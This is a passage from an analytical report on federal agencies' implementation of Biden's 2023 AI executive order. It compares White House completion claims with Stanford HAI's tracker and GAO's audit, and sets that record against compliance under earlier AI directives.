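Stanford has used both of the lower figures. The February article put the success rate at 90 percent, while a later summary page, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, gives only the 52 percent. The 90 percent figure counts unfinished work as fully successful, while the 52 percent figure excludes cases where an agency did everything due by day 90 but still had a continuing duty. For example, the State Department satisfied one part of the order by running a pilot program for renewing visas inside the United States. Stanford still marked its work "in progress" because the department also had to keep enough visa appointments available for AI experts.

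By day 180, another 48 requirements had come due, bringing the total to 69. The White House said all 69 were complete, and Stanford confirmed 49 of them, or 71 percent.

Some of the other 20 were in progress, and others were rated "not verifiably implemented", which means only that outsiders could not tell whether agencies had done them. For example, Biden asked the Council of Economic Advisers for a report on AI's effects on the labor market, and the Department of Labor for one on helping workers whom AI displaces. Both were due to him on day 180, and he did not require either body to publish its report. The council published its analysis anyway, as a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President, and Stanford rated the task "implemented". The researchers could find no published report from Labor, so they rated its task "not verifiably implemented", although the department may well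 have delivered its report on time.

The Stanford researchers accepted that agencies had good reasons to keep some work secret. Nine agencies had assessed the risks of AI in critical infrastructure for the Department of Homeland Security, and publishing the details could have endangered national security. Even a list of agencies that had not finished might have revealed which ones were unprepared. The researchers also accepted some secrecy about the Commerce Department's dealings with AI developers, and they recognized that the order's short deadlines left little time for public reporting.

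Those reasons do not explain the lack of public evidence on transportation. The White House said that the Department of Transportation had set up a Cross-Modal Executive Working Group and directed several councils and committees to advise on the safe use of AI. Stanford found no specific information about either step outside the fact sheet. A short notice on the department's website could have confirmed both without any obvious risk to security.

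Still, the researchers praised the administration's openness, calling the January sheet "a welcome departure from prior opacity". They liked the table of actions and deadlines, and the web page on which NIST listed its own tasks. They also found early work on eight requirements that the White House had not mentioned. They wanted one central record of government action on AI. The website AI.gov had once served that purpose, but the administration had come to use it mainly for recruiting and for public comments on draft rules.

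Stanford's ratings involved judgment and were sometimes more generous than the order's wording justified. Biden told Labor to publish principles for employers that would cover, "at a minimum", the risk of job displacement. Stanford rated this "implemented" based on a page of questions and answers for federal contractors, while noting that the page did not mention job displacement. In other cases Stanford was strict. The Defense Department had 120 days to "enter into a contract" for a study of AI and biosecurity, and the White House reported that it had done so. Stanford rated this "in progress" because the National Academies, which were to carry out the study, were still forming a committee. A different team could therefore have reached a figure somewhat higher or lower than 71 percent from the same evidence.

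Stanford's last ratings, dated June 18, 2024, were based mostly on evidence up to the end of May. Its list of deadlines includes 32 or 33 more requirements due between then and the end of the order's first year. The White House announced their completion in July and October, but Stanford never checked those announcements.

### GAO's audit

In September 2024 GAO reported that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements it reviewed, which it had selected from more than 100. Each had to be due by the end of March 2024, affect AI management or hiring across the government, and have a clear deliverable. All 13 came from the parts of the order on the government's own use of AI, its workforce and White House coordination. The audit therefore did not cover compute reporting, NIST's guidance, civil rights or the research computing pilot. Limiting the sample to requirements with clear deliverables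 also made a high completion rate likely.

GAO's access to agencies' documents and officials let it check work that had left little public trace. Its auditors compared the documents with the order's wording and interviewed officials, including the presidential assistant who had organized the hiring task force. OMB, for example, gave them the invitation to the first meeting of the council of Chief AI Officers. Biden had also told the Technology Modernization Board, which recommends agency technology projects for funding, to "consider" giving priority to AI. Officials told GAO that the board had done so verbally at two meetings in November 2023. Nobody outside government could have confirmed those conversations, although the public did see the call for AI proposals that followed in February.

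GAO's auditors also counted presidential fact sheets as evidence, which Stanford had refused to do. This makes the audit less independent of the White House's claims, but the weakness is limited because GAO also cited a memorandum, a meeting or some other specific product for most of the 13 requirements.

A few of the "fully implemented" ratings are easier to question. One of the 13 tasks was to establish the White House AI Council, which the order itself did, so the task was complete as soon as Biden signed it. Another was for OMB to issue yearly instructions on how agencies should report their uses of AI. GAO accepted instructions from early 2023, months before the order, together with a draft update from March 2024 that OMB did not expect to finish until the end of the year. GAO's table listed no due date for either task, although every selected requirement was supposed to be due by March.

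GAO counted a requirement as fully implemented if the agency's evidence "fully satisfied" it as of June 2024, even if the agency had finished late. The result therefore supports the claim that agencies did this work, but not that they did it on time.

### Two tests of "on schedule"

One of GAO's 13 tasks was about five months late. Biden gave the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages government buildings and purchasing, 90 days to "develop and issue" a framework for prioritizing some new technologies, starting with generative AI. The framework was for FedRAMP, the program that reviews the security of cloud services before agencies use them. GAO listed the task as due in January 2024 and the framework as issued on June 27.

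GSA had a draft at the deadline. FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024) is dated January 26, two days before day 90, and is marked "DRAFT PRE-DECISIONAL" on its cover. According to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024), the agency then received more than 200 comments and made several changes. It dropped a plan to judge AI services by set benchmarks and asked instead for "model cards", standard documents that describe a model's intended uses and limits. It also required AI services in the program to get an agency's consent before using government data for general AI training.

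GSA had done most of the work on the framework by January. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FedRAMP Finalizes Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* described the final version as very close to the draft, with one key change, the switch to model cards. But the order provided that the framework would apply for at least two years "from the date of its issuance", which makes sense only if issuing the framework put it into force. Cloud companies could not apply for priority until June 27, when GSA opened the first application period.

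The White House had no basis for counting GSA's framework as complete when it announced in January that agencies had completed all the 90-day actions. It repeated the mistake in its April fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), where it wrote that agencies had completed each 90-day action "on time", two months before GSA issued the framework.

A second problem with the April sheet is that the White House listed a Defense Department pilot among actions "reported today as complete" but wrote that the department had "made progress on a pilot". Section 4.3(b) of the order required Defense and Homeland Security each to "develop plans for, conduct, and complete an operational pilot project" by day 180. The pilots were to use AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical government software, with Defense responsible for national security systems and Homeland Security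 for the rest.

Homeland Security announced on April 29 that its cybersecurity agency had completed a pilot, but the White House said only that Defense had made "progress" on one, which is not the same as completing it. For Defense, the Stanford HAI tracker cites a DefenseScoop article of May 24, almost a month after the deadline, in which an Army Cyber Command spokesperson said that the department had designated a tool called Panoptic Junction for the purpose. Stanford rated the joint requirement "in progress" and added that secrecy probably prevented fuller reporting. Secrecy might keep a finished pilot out of public view, but it does not explain why the White House, which had the department's own report, chose the word "progress".

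Both departments also had to report the results of their pilots to the president's national security adviser by July 26. The White House's July claim covered those reports, but Stanford never rated them.

These two cases show that the White House was wrong to say "all", and that its error went beyond the few days' delay in Labor's request for comments or the DNA screening framework. They are only two of the 69 actions due by day 180, so they do not suggest that agencies missed deadlines often.

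### Trackers that relayed the claims

Law firms also followed the order for their clients, but their summaries mostly relayed what the White House had said rather than independently confirming it. In January, Akin Gump wrote in *White House Announces Key AI Actions Following October Executive Order* (2024) that departments had "reported" completion, and in April it wrote that the White House had "announced" it. Mintz (2024) also attributed the April claim to the White House, but wrote in its own voice of "actions completed pursuant to the AI EO".

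A&O Shearman's *Nine Months of Progress*, which covers the July sheet, cites the January sheet for agencies "achieving all 90-day deadlines," although by July GSA had publicly issued its framework five months late. Repeating a claim this way can make it look like an established fact. Orrick's *Biden-Harris Administration provides update on AI accomplishments* (2024) more cautiously describes the October sheet as the administration's account of its own accomplishments.

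Attribution was enough for the law firms, whose clients mainly needed to know which new rules and guidance might affect them. But when four firms' websites repeat the same completion claim, a reader still has only one source for it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy did compare GSA's draft with the final text, but it examined how the submission requirements for cloud companies had changed.

### The record under earlier orders

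Despite these gaps, agencies did much better than they had under earlier AI directives. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022) examined two executive orders from Trump's first term and a 2020 law. The researchers could publicly verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. About half or more of the agencies had failed to file an inventory of their AI uses, and the researchers blamed a "leadership vacuum" and a lack of capacity.

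The comparison with 71 percent is encouraging but inexact. The earlier figure covers all requirements, whereas the later one covers only those whose deadlines had passed, and agencies tend to carry out requirements with deadlines more reliably. But agencies had two to almost four years to comply with the earlier orders and only about seven months to comply with Biden's. Stanford partly credited Congress for the improvement, because it had responded to Stanford's criticisms with hearings and requests for regular updates. Stanford also credited Biden's order for its clearer tasks, responsibilities and timelines.

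Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) makes a narrower comparison, using public data up to October 20, 2024. OMB's memorandum M-24-10 required agencies to publish either a plan for complying with it or a written statement that they did not use AI. Of 35 large agencies, 86 percent did so. Only 12 percent of the agencies covered by Trump's 2019 order on AI leadership had published the AI plans that order required.

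The two percentages measure different documents from different groups of agencies. The 2019 plans had to identify an agency's legal powers to regulate AI, which is harder than declaring that it uses no AI. The 86 percent also includes late filers. Of the 24 major departments and agencies, 19 published on time and the other five within several weeks. Of the 11 other large agencies, three were on time, three were a few weeks late and five had published nothing by the study's cutoff. In total, 22 of the 35, or 63 percent, met the deadline. Smaller agencies were less likely to publish. Of all 266 agencies that the researchers examined, 55 had published a plan or statement.

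Stanford also read the plans, which neither its tracker ratings nor the White House's count of actions required. Of the 42 agencies that filed a plan, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI and 25 said they were developing guidance on generative AI. Only 14 specified safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and nine explained how they were putting those safeguards into practice.
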